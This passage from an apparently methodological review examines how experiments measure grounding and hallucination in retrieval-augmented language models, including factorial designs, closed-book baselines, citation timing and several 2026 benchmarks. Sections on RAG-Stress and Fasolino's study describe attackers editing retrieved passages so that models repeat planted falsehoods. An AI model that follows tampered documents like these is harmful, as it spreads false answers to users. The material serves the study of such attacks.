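Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, uses hand-picked evidence to calculate how much of the available gain a pipeline achieves. Let *S*<sub>none</sub>, *S*<sub>pipeline</sub> and *S*<sub>picked</sub> be the scores with no evidence, with the pipeline's usual evidence and with hand-picked evidence, for the same model, questions and instructions. The share is

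(*S*<sub>pipeline</sub> − *S*<sub>none</sub>) / (*S*<sub>picked</sub> − *S*<sub>none</sub>).

Suppose two pipelines both score 0.60, and both would score 0.70 with hand-picked evidence. If one scores 0.10 without evidence, it achieves 0.50/0.60, or 83%, of the available gain. If the other scores 0.50 without evidence, it achieves 0.10/0.20, or 50%. This share is meaningless when hand-picked evidence doesn't improve the score, which can happen if the model already knows the answers. It can also exceed 100%, because the person who picked the evidence may have left out a helpful neighboring sentence.

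An average gain doesn't show that retrieval was responsible for any particular correct answer. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) sets two conditions for crediting retrieval with a correct answer: the model could not have answered correctly without the evidence, and the evidence changed its answer.

### Interactions and factorial designs

A constraint can have one effect when the evidence is good and a very different one when it is poor or missing. Statisticians call this an interaction. Detecting it requires a factorial design, which tests every combination of the mechanisms. With evidence and one constraint, there are four arms: neither, evidence alone, the constraint alone, and both.

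*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) reports scores for roughly these four. Six models answered 125 questions, with or without facts from a knowledge graph, a database of short statements such as "Sungkyunkwan University, country, South Korea". The score, from 0 to 1, measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the reference answer.

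| Instruction | No facts | Correct facts |
|---|---|---|
| Free to use own knowledge | 0.299 | 0.627 |
| Use only the supplied facts | 0.035 | 0.579 |

The restriction lowered the score by 0.264 when there were no facts and by 0.048 when the facts were correct. If the effects of the facts and the restriction were additive, the arm with both would score 0.299 + 0.328 − 0.264 = 0.363. It scored 0.579, so the interaction is 0.216. A developer who tested the restriction by adding it to a closed-book model would therefore conclude that it was very harmful, even though removing it from the finished pipeline would make little difference.

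The effect of a constraint can also depend on the quality of the evidence. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a strict instruction, to trust the documents even when they appear mistaken, with a soft one that let the model overrule them. They also edited one statement in a document so that it supported a wrong answer. On a set of trivia questions, seven commercial models averaged about 90% accuracy with the unedited documents under either instruction. Among questions they had answered correctly without documents, the models gave the planted answer to 21.9% under the strict instruction and 9.8% under the soft one when shown the edited documents. A test that used only accurate documents would have missed this difference.

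A full factorial design with *k* mechanisms that can each be on or off has 2<sup>*k*</sup> arms, so the seven kinds of constraint described earlier would need 128. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, studied eight stages of a RAG pipeline with two to five options each, a total of 30,720 combinations. They estimated that running them all would cost about $600,000 in model fees alone. They planned to run 242 and completed 167, too few to estimate every pairwise interaction directly. They could still compare the gain of a combined pipeline with the sum of the separate gains. For three changes that each improved retrieval when tested alone, the separate gains predicted a joint improvement of 46.6%, but the pipeline that combined them improved by only 17.2%. Gains in faithfulness to the retrieved text were closer to additive, so an experimenter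 can't assume that interactions will be large or small without testing for them.

A team with a small budget can run the full design for the two or three mechanisms most likely to interact and keep the rest of the pipeline fixed.

### What has to stay fixed

Apart from the mechanism under test, the arms should have the same:

- model version;
- questions;
- retrieved passages, in the same order;
- sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how much the output varies between runs;
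- limit on the length of the answer;
- permission to abstain;
- scoring.

*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar standard for experiments on reasoning models. Experimenters can easily break this standard. In a first version of the knowledge-graph study, Canedo restricted only the arm with facts, because the restriction seemed to have no purpose in the arm without them. On questions that required four linked facts, supplying the facts appeared to lower the score by 0.338. When both arms had the restriction, the facts raised the score by 0.147, although there were only 12 such questions and the gain could be due to chance. The apparent harm arose because only the arm without facts was allowed to use its memory, and Canedo retracted the finding.

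The questions can differ between arms by accident. Canedo also compared prompts with only the essential facts, with 25 facts and with 50. The program skipped any question that had too few facts to fill the prompt, which left 125, 77 and 105 questions in the three arms. On the 77 questions that all three arms shared, the scores were 0.752, 0.737 and 0.730, and no difference was distinguishable from chance. When each arm was scored on all of its own questions, prompts with 25 facts seemed much better than prompts with only the essential ones, at 0.737 against 0.591.

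Changing the prompt can change which passages the search returns, and *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that retrieval was highly sensitive to prompt structure. The safest approach is to retrieve once, save the passages and give the same ones to every arm that receives evidence. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) did this when it compared different hints in the prompt, and kept the passages in the same order. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) used the same questions, prompts, models and scoring in both arms, but different documents. One arm received every article that contained the necessary evidence, plus 20 others, while the other searched 609 articles. The difference in their results therefore reflects the size of the collection as well as the method.

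*RECON* (2026), a benchmark for questions over long case files, is a good example of how to match sampling settings. Its closed-book runs used the same temperature, number of retries and output format as its main tests. An equal length limit may still cut off more answers in one arm than in another, so the limit should be high enough that answers are rarely cut off.

Offering "not enough information" as an answer encourages the model to abstain, so if only the constrained prompt offers it, the comparison measures the effect of that option along with everything else. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of accurate and misleading passages and gave every question the same "Insufficient information" option in the same position.

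Scoring can favor an arm when the constraint changes the format of the answers. In the knowledge-graph study, the restricted prompt asked for a line beginning "Answer:", whereas the free prompt usually produced ordinary prose, which the scoring program read using a fallback rule. When the facts were correct, the restriction appeared to lower the score by 0.045 with this rule on and to raise it by 0.039 when the same answers were scored with the rule off. Both results were statistically significant, and Canedo concluded that the experiment could not measure this effect. Both changes are much smaller than the loss of 0.264 without facts, so the restriction and the facts almost certainly interact, but the figure of 0.216 is not reliable. The prompts for the free arms with and without facts were also worded differently.

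### An experiment in which the closed-book model did better

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) ran three of the six arms as part of a study of tampering, in which an attacker alters passages after a pipeline has retrieved them. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that, once compressed, could run on a computer with 8 GB of memory. For each question, the pipeline retrieved three passages from a fact-checking dataset, to which Fasolino had added ten passages. Fasolino prompted the model to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" or reply "Not enough information". Each control arm had 147 runs, drawn from 37 distinct questions.

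| Arm | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence and constraint | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| Closed-book | 83.7% | 0% |
| Irrelevant evidence and constraint | 0% | 100% |

The model answered eight questions correctly from memory but got them wrong or abstained when given retrieved passages. The search had missed the relevant text for all eight. For example, when asked which team Kaepernick played for, the model answered "San Francisco 49ers" from memory but "Not enough information" with the passages.

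The six-point gap doesn't show that the passages confused the model, because the closed-book arm not only lacked the passages but also had a different instruction, which told the model to answer from its own knowledge. Fasolino acknowledges the imperfect match and explains that an instruction to answer only from the context is undefined when there is no context. Canedo did run an arm with the restriction but no facts, writing "No facts are available" in their place. For Fasolino's experiment, though, an arm with the passages and no constraint would be more useful. If the model named the 49ers in that arm despite the unhelpful passages, that would show that the instruction caused the lost answer.

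The arm with irrelevant evidence suggests that this would happen. The model abstained in all 147 runs, even though it knew most of the answers. This arm was the worst when scored for accuracy, but when scored for grounding it did exactly what the prompt asked, since the passages supported no answer. The questions were also about well-known people and places, which favors a model working from memory. The closed-book score would probably be far lower on questions about a company's private records.

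These controls come from a second attempt. The original study was supposed to compare answers when none, one, two or all three of the passages had been altered. Its program converted the requested proportion *p* into a number of passages *m* by the rule

*m* = max(1, ⌊3*p*⌋),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For *p* = 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the rule gives 1, 1, 2 and 3. It can never give zero, so the supposedly clean baseline contained an altered passage wherever the program found something to change. Some of the answers in it placed the Eiffel Tower in Madrid.

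The original scores had shown signs of the problem. Each run paired an answer from untouched passages with one from passages that the program had processed. At the supposed zero level, 115 of the 147 answers from untouched passages were correct, compared with 102 from processed passages. Only the answer from untouched passages was correct in 14 pairs, and only the other answer was correct in one. Fasolino had attributed this difference to random variation and strict scoring, but a reviewer considered it too lopsided for that explanation. In the new study, the program confirms that the two prompts are identical before it generates a clean pair. The two answers matched word for word in 88.4% of these pairs, with 115 correct answers on one side and 114 on the other. The model's output still varied, but neither side benefited. Running the same arm twice is an easy way to test any comparison for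 errors.

Fasolino withdrew four claims, including the clean baseline and a headline fall in accuracy from 77.9% to 43.5%. The 77.9% came from a different arm. Within the arm that received altered passages, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 43.5%. Fasolino also withdrew a ranking of three kinds of alteration, because the program had not applied them in equal amounts. When it tried to change a number in all three passages, it succeeded only 6% of the time, because most passages contained no suitable number.

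The remaining claim was that unsupported answers became rarer as tampering increased. An answer counted as unsupported if fewer than 30% of its words appeared in the passages, and every abstention counted as supported. Abstentions rose with tampering, which helped lower the unsupported share from 28.9% to 12.2%. Among answers that made a claim, the share fell only from 33.1% to 25.4%, and not steadily. The measure also compared answers with the altered passages, so an answer that copied a falsehood from them counted as supported. That is appropriate for testing grounding, but not for testing whether the pipeline resists tampering.

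### Scoring answers written without evidence

Fasolino scored the control arms on correctness, which requires no passages. To compare grounding, an evaluator has to decide what counts as evidence for an answer that the model wrote without passages. Each of the three main options can favor one of the arms.

One option is for the evaluator to take a claim from the finished output, such as "The trial took place in Norway", and search for any document that supports it. This favors the closed-book model if the constrained pipeline's claims must be supported by the few passages it received, because the search can draw on many more documents. Using the same search for both arms removes that advantage, but the score then measures whether support exists anywhere, not whether the pipeline had it. Also, as Yu and colleagues point out, a claim that an open search fails to confirm may still be true, so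 it should count as unknown.

Another option is to check both arms against one reference collection, as the FActScore study did with Wikipedia. This favors whichever arm drew its evidence from that collection. The bias is greatest when the collection is the constrained pipeline's own evidence, such as the list in the engineering-tool experiment.

But the same procedure can be useful as a control. Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts*, had a model write reports on 100 chest X-rays, either from the image alone or with reports on similar images from other patients. They counted a finding as a hallucination if it appeared in the retrieved reports and the model's report but not in the radiologist's. The image-only arm must score zero by this definition because it has no retrieved reports. They therefore estimated how often such matches occur by chance by comparing the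 image-only reports with the reports that retrieval would have supplied. The rate was 18%, so chance explains only a small part of the difference between the image-only arm and the arms with retrieval, which scored 76% with the retrieved reports and 98% with deliberately mismatched ones.

The evaluator can also score whether answers are true, regardless of whether the evidence supports them. This favors the closed-book model on well-known subjects and the constrained pipeline on recent, obscure or private ones, so the choice of questions may decide the result. *RECON* removed questions that at least two of three models could answer closed-book. This suits a test of how models use documents, but it guarantees a low closed-book score on the remaining questions. *RECON* warns against treating that score as an independent baseline.

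An evaluator who looks only at a truth score can also miss an increase in unsupported claims. In the X-ray study, retrieval doubled a measure of clinical accuracy, from 0.201 to 0.402, while the share of reports with at least one unsupported finding rose from 32% to 80%.

The evidence-only arm avoids most of these difficulties. It receives the same passages as the constrained pipeline, so an evaluator can check the outputs of both against those passages. The closed-book arm is still useful for measuring truth, but it does not need a grounding score.

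### Citations written during or after the answer

A pipeline can also have the model draft an answer first, then find sources and attach citations in a later step. In the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), 18% of the approaches that use external evidence work in this order, while 58% retrieve the evidence before the model writes.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares the two orders on four datasets. Its two basic RAG versions, which both use Llama 3.1 8B, are the most closely matched. "Correctness" combines citation precision and recall against reference citations, and "coverage" is the share of reference citations that appear in the response.

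| Dataset | Correctness, during | Correctness, after | Coverage, during | Coverage, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 0.319 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.620 |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.577 | 0.780 |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 0.282 | 0.272 | 0.802 | 0.814 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 0.769 | 0.671 | 0.702 | 0.754 |

Adding citations after generation gave higher coverage than writing them during generation on all four datasets, but lower correctness on three. Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations afterwards for high-stakes uses and writing them during generation where precision matters most. The case for the first recommendation is weaker than it looks. They define coverage and recall almost identically, yet the ALCE figures for citations added afterwards are 0.620 for coverage and 0.277 for recall, so it is unclear what the extra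 coverage consists of. Human reviewers did rate answers with citations added afterwards as correct more often (78% against 69%), but those figures average over all the methods, including some that had no counterpart in the other group.

The two versions also differed in more than when they cited. On FEVER, the version that cited during generation had to write the statement along with its citation, while the version that cited afterwards attached a citation to a fixed statement. The sample prompt for citing during generation restricts the model to the numbered context sentences, but the sample prompt for citing afterwards does not.

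*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) measures the choice of document separately from the fit between claim and quotation. In one setup, Gemma 3 12B wrote quotations as it answered. In the other, the same model drafted an answer, and a search step then matched the answer's sentences to passages. The document score combines precision and recall against reference documents, and the similarity score measures how close in meaning a claim is to its quotation. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

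| Dataset | Right document, during | Right document, after | Similarity, during | Similarity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA (general questions) | 18.2 | 93.7 | 63.6 | 42.9 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 36.6 | 47.4 | 69.4 | 57.3 |
| ExpertQA (32 fields) | 42.2 | 82.5 | 69.2 | 42.4 |

The added citations pointed to the right document more often, but their passages were less similar to the claims. Their advantage in finding documents came partly from an easy search, since ASQA supplied fewer than two documents per question on average. The gap in similarity may also be partly artificial, because a model that writes a claim and its quotation together tends to make them sound alike. Yeginbergen and colleagues caution that this can raise the similarity score whether or not the source supports the claim.

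## How much do constraints reduce unsupported output when the model is held fixed?

When Menxhiqi and Marinova asked commercial models to recommend engineering software, about two thirds of the tools the models named were missing from the database of 82 permitted tools. Adding three constraints reduced that share to about 7%. Each model had the same questions and sampling settings with and without the constraints, so the constraints caused the drop. It is unclear how much of the drop reflects better grounding, because the unconstrained models had no information about which tools were permitted.

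### Three constraints in six combinations

The 82 tools belong to Online-CADCOM, a website that helps engineers choose software for designing circuit boards and other electronics. Menxhiqi and Marinova built three constraints that they could switch on and off:

- Database records: the prompt describes the relevant tools and related ones, usually in 2,000 to 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and ends with the names of all 82.
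- A closed list: the prompt repeats the 82 names at several points and orders the model to recommend nothing else.
- A required format: the model must answer in JSON, a text format with labeled fields, and must fill in the name and ID of each tool.

They wrote 12 questions for each of four areas (circuit-board design, circuit-board calculators, switched-mode power supplies and transformers) and asked each model every question three times. This gave 144 answers per model under each combination of constraints, though repeated questions provide less information than 144 different ones would. They tested three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google under six combinations in January 2026, and tested those models' successors under the same six in February. With extra runs in the models' reasoning modes, the total came to 6,912 calls. The journal *AI* has since published a peer-reviewed version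 of the study.

The score is the share of distinct tool names in the answers that do not appear in the database. The table shows the average score for the three models in each generation.

| Constraints | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | 66.7% |
| Database records | 22.1% | 19.1% |
| Closed list | 12.2% | 8.2% |
| JSON format | 75.4% | 81.8% |
| Records and list | 11.0% | 8.1% |
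| All three | 6.8% | 7.5% |

The closed list accounted for most of the reduction. Adding the database records lowered the rate by only 1.2 points in the first generation and 0.1 in the second. The records may have helped the models choose more suitable tools, but the score doesn't measure this, because any permitted tool passes however badly it fits the question. Reasoning modes didn't help. Under all three constraints they averaged 7.8% in both generations, and they usually took longer to answer.

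The effect of the JSON format depended on the other constraints. Used alone, it raised the rate by 10.1 points in the first generation and 15.1 in the second. When added to the records and the list together, it lowered the rate by 4.2 points in the first generation and 0.6 in the second. Nearly all of the 4.2-point drop came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate fell from 22.6% to 11.3%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rose slightly. Menxhiqi and Marinova left out two of the eight possible combinations, records with JSON and the list with JSON, so their experiment can't show whether the records or the list keeps the format from raising the rate.

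### A baseline that never saw the list

In one unconstrained answer, GPT-5.2 recommended Altium Designer, OrCAD and Cadence Allegro. All three are real products, but none is in the database, so every recommendation counted as a hallucination. With all the constraints on, the model answered the same question with KiCad, PCB Calculator and Impedance Calculator, and the hallucination rate fell to zero, although an engineer might well have preferred the first answer.

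The arm with database records is a fairer baseline for the other two constraints, because its prompt already contained the 82 names. Adding the records alone accounts for 74% of the total drop in the first generation and 80% in the second. The closed list and the format together then cut the remaining rate by 69% and 61%. These effects are large, but smaller than the 89.6% and 88.8% from comparing the full set of constraints with the uninformed baseline. Menxhiqi and Marinova accept that the larger figures are an upper bound, since their baseline included no attempt to prevent the problem.

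Menxhiqi classified the 197 most frequent off-list names by hand, looking for a product page, a code repository or a Wikipedia entry. These names made up 76.5% of the off-list mentions that remained after a filter removed very generic words.

| What the name referred to | Mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A real tool outside the database | 9,277 | 59.3% |
| A tool in the database, named inexactly | 3,542 | 22.6% |
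| No particular tool, e.g. "Practical Tips" | 2,815 | 18.0% |
| An invented tool | 0 | 0.0% |

The matching program accepts only small differences in names. A shortened name must be more than 55% as long as the full one to match, so an answer that called Saturn PCB Toolkit "Saturn" would count as off the list, even though the tool is in the database.

The count of zero invented tools is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers only 197 frequently mentioned names. Those names averaged 79 mentions each, while the roughly 2,700 unclassified names averaged fewer than two. A model that makes up a name will probably make up a different one next time, so invented names are unlikely to be among the most frequent, and some of the unclassified names may be inventions.

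The classification also pools all six combinations, so it mostly describes the ones that produced the most off-list names. Under all three constraints, about 7.4% of mentions were off the list. Tools classified as real accounted for 2.9 percentage points of that, or 5.3 if every ambiguous name was a real tool. By this count, real tools were probably a minority of these off-list names, although the paper's abstract describes them as the majority. Many of the rest were inexact names or labels.

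*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) gives a better idea of how often models invent names. When five models wrote code, 3.6% to 5.0% of the software packages they named were hallucinated, depending on the model. These rates may not carry over to engineering tools, but they show that an off-list rate of 65% can be far higher than the rate at which models invent names.

### Rates per answer

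Under all three constraints, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went off the list for 13.3% of the tools it named, yet 91.7% of its answers contained at least one off-list name. The length of the answers explains most of this gap. The model named 19 tools per answer on average, and if each had an independent 13.3% chance of being off the list, the share of affected answers would be

1 − (1 − 0.133)<sup>19</sup> = 93%.

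The same formula fails for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a rate of 11.3% and named 15.6 tools per answer. The formula predicts that 85% of its answers would be affected, but only 59.0% were. Its off-list names were concentrated in two areas, making up 26.3% of mentions for circuit-board design and 14.9% for circuit-board calculators, but only about 2% for power supplies and transformers. Applying the formula to each area separately and averaging the results gives 61%, close to the observed figure. The table shows both predictions for the four models whose observed shares the paper reports, assuming each model named the same number of tools in every area.

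| Model | Off-list mentions | Tools per answer | Predicted from one rate | Predicted from area rates | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.3% | 8.8 | 38% | 35% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.9% | 8.0 | 39% | 34% | 32.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 15.6 | 85% | 61% | 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.3% | 19.0 | 93% | 87% | 91.7% |

Replacing Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 would raise the rate per mention by two points, but it would raise the share of answers that need correcting from about three in five to nine in ten. Two models can also rank in opposite orders on the two measures. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, GPT-5.4 mini had the highest rate per package named but the lowest per answer, mainly because it refused 31.5% of the prompts.

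### Names that the detector missed

A program extracted the tool names from the answers. In JSON, it could read them from the labeled fields. In free text, it searched for the 82 permitted names, a set of well-known outside products, and patterns such as a phrase ending in "Designer" or "Simulator". The program is therefore unlikely to miss a permitted name in free text, but it doesn't count an off-list name that matches none of these searches.

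Menxhiqi and Marinova tested the program on a sample of 25 unconstrained free-text answers and 25 JSON answers written under all three constraints. It correctly identified 485 names and missed 28, an overall detection rate of 94.5%. The rate for free text must be lower, because 27 of the 28 missed names were there. Fully constrained answers averaged about 13 names, so the JSON answers probably contained about 325 of the 485 identified names, which leaves about 160 for the free text. On that estimate, the program found 160 of 187 names in free text, or 86%.

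If all 27 missed names were off the list, the true unconstrained rate for the first generation would be about

(0.653 × 160 + 27) / 187 = 70.3%.

The same correction for the second generation gives 71.5%. JSON answers need almost no correction, so the two main comparisons change in opposite directions.

| | First generation, reported | First generation, corrected | Second generation, reported | Second generation, corrected |
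|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction under all three constraints | 89.6% | 90.3% | 88.8% | 89.5% |
| Increase under JSON alone | 10.1 points | 5.1 points | 15.1 points | 10.3 points |

As Menxhiqi and Marinova point out, the missed names make the overall reduction look slightly too small. They also make the harm from JSON alone look too large, accounting for about half of the reported increase in the first generation and a third in the second. These corrections are rough because they rest on 25 free-text answers.

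Labels such as "Practical Tips" may inflate the JSON result further. A model that has to fill a tool-name field may put a heading there, which the program then counts as an off-list tool. The sample of 50 included no JSON-only answers, so it can't show how often this happened. In the extreme case, all 2,815 labels in the classification came from the 864 JSON-only answers, about three per answer. If those answers also averaged 13 names, removing the labels would lower their rate from 78.6% (the average for the two generations) to about 71%, level with the corrected baseline.

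The real effect is probably between that extreme and the reported figures. All six models had a higher rate with JSON alone than with no constraints, and GPT-5.2's increase of 25 points is too large for an average correction to explain. If the pressure to fill required fields is the cause, as Menxhiqi and Marinova suspect, adding more required fields should increase the effect, but they have not yet tested this.

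### The same models with and without web search

Checking is easy when there is a closed list of permitted answers, but most questions have no such list. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on open questions and ran two of the models both with and without web search. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A language model playing the user asks a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so each conversation has three answers. The tested model is prompted to cite a source for every factual claim.

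A claim counts as a hallucination if the judge can't find the cited source as described, or if the source doesn't fully support the claim. For example, one answer cited a real paper on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and said the questions covered "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, the answers to its questions should not change over time, so the claim failed even though the reference was correct. Programming answers rarely cite sources, so each is judged as a whole and fails if it contains an invented package, import, function or argument.

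To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each subject except programming and checked up to five claims per answer, for at most 1,500 claims per subject. They checked all 600 programming answers.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
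| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming (answers) | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and lowered it by 29% for GPT-5.2. Two of the eight rates rose, for Opus on programming and for GPT-5.2 on legal cases, but both increases are small enough that they could be due to chance. The averages mix shares of claims with shares of answers, so the separate rows are more informative.

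Search was better at correcting references than at making claims match their sources. On research questions, the share of claims with a bad reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus. The share whose content lacked support fell from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus. These content figures include nearly all the claims with bad references, because the judge automatically fails a claim's content if it can't verify the source. Among claims with a good reference, the content failed about 64% of the time for GPT-5.2 without search and 48% with it, and about 74% and 24% for Opus.

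Fan and colleagues suggest that the kinds of sources each model retrieved explain some of the difference between the models. GPT-5.2 more often retrieved research papers, many of which exist mainly as PDFs that the models could not open from the search results. Opus relied more on encyclopedic pages. A model that finds the right paper but can't read it may give a correct reference and still get the details wrong.

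Both versions of each model had to cite sources, so the comparison estimates the effect of adding search, not the effect of the citation rule itself. A closed-book model that must cite has to produce titles, authors and page numbers from memory, much as a model with a required tool-name field has to produce a name. Some of the failures without search may come from this requirement, but finding out how many would require testing the closed-book version without the citation rule.

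The two versions also didn't answer all the same questions. The simulated user based each follow-up on the conversation so far, so the second and third questions could differ between a model with search and the same model without it. Comparing only the scores for the first answers would be cleaner.

The judge, GPT-5 mini, agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of content verdicts for research questions, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%. Some of its errors came from being too strict, such as rejecting a reference because the page range ended at 644 instead of 645. Such errors could easily account for a two-point change in a rate, but they matter little when search changes the rate by 54 points.

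### Claims passed along a chain of models

Unsupported material can also build up in a pipeline when one model's output becomes the next model's input. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed claims through five models in a row and tested whether a record of each claim's origin (its provenance) would keep the claim intact.

The claims came from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and were ones that the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts. The paper doesn't give the number of claims, but its percentages fit 500, each run three times. At every stage, a model had to write "a concise verified summary" for the next stage, although it received no new evidence to check anything against. In the baseline, the model received and returned plain text. In the other arm, it received a record with the claim, its support status,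 source, evidence and history, and returned the claim and the record as JSON.

Five small open-weight models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, each ran a chain alone. They also formed one mixed chain, in the order Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Granite. The table compares the final output with the original claim.

| After five stages | One model, text only | One model, with record | Mixed chain, text only | Mixed chain, with record |
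|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning as the original | 62.7% | 97.0% | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Contradicts the original | 11.4% | 1.6% | 20.7% | 2.1% |
| Share of the output that is unsupported addition | 31.1% | 2.1% | 59.0% | 2.9% |

Without a record, most of the loss of meaning in the mixed chain happened late. The share of claims that kept their original meaning was still 79.3% after Llama but fell to 41.6% after Mistral. Cao and Dou tested only one order of models, so they can't tell whether Mistral was unusually error-prone or any model would have done badly at that point.

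The record made a very large difference to the score, but the score doesn't measure grounding. The original claims had no support, and a chain that repeats them word for word gets a perfect score. A model that deleted an unsupported claim would score badly. So would one that added "this has not been verified", because neither the claim nor the evidence implies that statement. Models given the record could put such a warning in its separate field for support status instead.

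The two arms also differed in format. The baseline models had to write a summary, whereas the others had to return a claim in a labeled field, which makes copying easy. In the mixed chain, the first three models added no unsupported details when they had the record, as we would expect if they had copied the claim. An arm with the claim in a JSON field, but no information about its origin, would show whether the record or the format made the difference.

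Mistral returned a complete record for only 64.6% of claims. Granite, the next model in the chain, scored 99.9%, but that score is relative to the record it received, which may already have been incomplete.

### What each experiment counts as a failure

The same output can pass one of these tests and fail another.

| Output | Online-CADCOM | HalluHard | Provenance chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real tool outside the database, with a source that supports its description | Fails | Passes | Passes if the original claim said the same |
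| A permitted tool with an invented feature and a real but irrelevant source | Passes | Fails | Fails if a model added the feature along the way |
| An unsupported claim repeated word for word | Passes if it names no off-list tool | Fails | Passes |

The HalluHard score is the closest of the three to grounding because it measures whether a named source supports a claim. The Online-CADCOM score measures compliance with a list, and the chain score measures how faithfully models pass on what they receive. Averaging the three reductions would therefore be meaningless.

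Each experiment found fewer failures overall, by its own measure, when the models had relevant material to work from. Failures fell by around 90% or more where a model could comply by copying a name or a sentence from its prompt, but by only 29% and 50% where it had to find a source and describe the contents correctly. The three experiments differ too much to establish that being able to copy caused the larger reductions, but it would also explain why search corrected many references and left many content errors.

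The JSON experiments fit the same explanation. The format seemed to do harm when the model had no permitted names to put in the fields, but results improved greatly when JSON was combined with a prompt that supplied a claim to copy.

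## What do tests of finished products and of their users show?

Experiments with a fixed model can show what a constraint does, but a law firm that buys a research tool needs to know how often the whole product is wrong. Testing the product as sold is the realistic way to find out, because the test includes the real document collection and search step, along with any hidden checks. However, two products usually differ in all of these. If one makes fewer unsupported claims, the cause could be a better model, a larger collection, a stricter prompt or an interface that steers users toward easier questions, and an outsider can't switch off one part at a time to find out which.

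### Three legal research tools and GPT-4

Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three retrieval products and to GPT-4 without retrieval. The products were Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Ask Practical Law AI searches only guides and articles by the company's lawyers. The researchers registered the questions publicly in March 2024, before the evaluation, so they could not pick questions to suit the results. Eighty questions concerned general legal research, 70 depended on a jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise.

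People with legal training coded every answer by hand. They first marked each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and a single false statement made the whole answer incorrect. They then judged, for correct answers only, whether the citations supported the key points. Incorrect answers and answers whose citations didn't support the key points counted as hallucinated, while refusals and correct answers without the necessary citations counted as incomplete.

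| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 (65%) | 37 (18%) | 34 (17%) | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 (42%) | 51 (25%) | 66 (33%) | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 (20%) | 128 (63%) | 34 (17%) | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 98 (49%) | 17 (8%) | 87 (43%) | 47% |

All three products hallucinated on fewer questions than GPT-4, but only Lexis+ AI is clearly better when incomplete answers are excluded. GPT-4 also had instructions not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably led to fewer refusals and more errors than a cautious prompt would have. Westlaw's tool appears to run on a version of GPT-4, but comparing it with GPT-4 can't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the prompts and perhaps the model versions differed.

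The mix of questions also affects how the tools compare. On 20 questions about well-established rules, such as the four factors of fair use, GPT-4 hallucinated once and Westlaw's tool nine times. On 30 questions taken from Supreme Court cases, GPT-4 hallucinated 7 times and Westlaw's tool 14 times. On the other 152 questions, GPT-4 hallucinated on 52% and Westlaw's tool on 28%. These groups are small, but a test made up mostly of textbook law could have ranked GPT-4 ahead.

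Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. If errors were independent and equally common per word in both tools, Lexis+ AI's error rate of 21% would rise to about 31% at Westlaw's average answer length. Westlaw's actual rate was 44%, so length explains a little under half of the gap.

To check the labeling, a fourth person labeled 48 of the answers without seeing the original labels and chose the same label for 85.4% of those answers. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77. Disagreement on about one answer in seven could shift a tool's rate by several percentage points, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between 17% and 33%.

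### Real citations, wrong law

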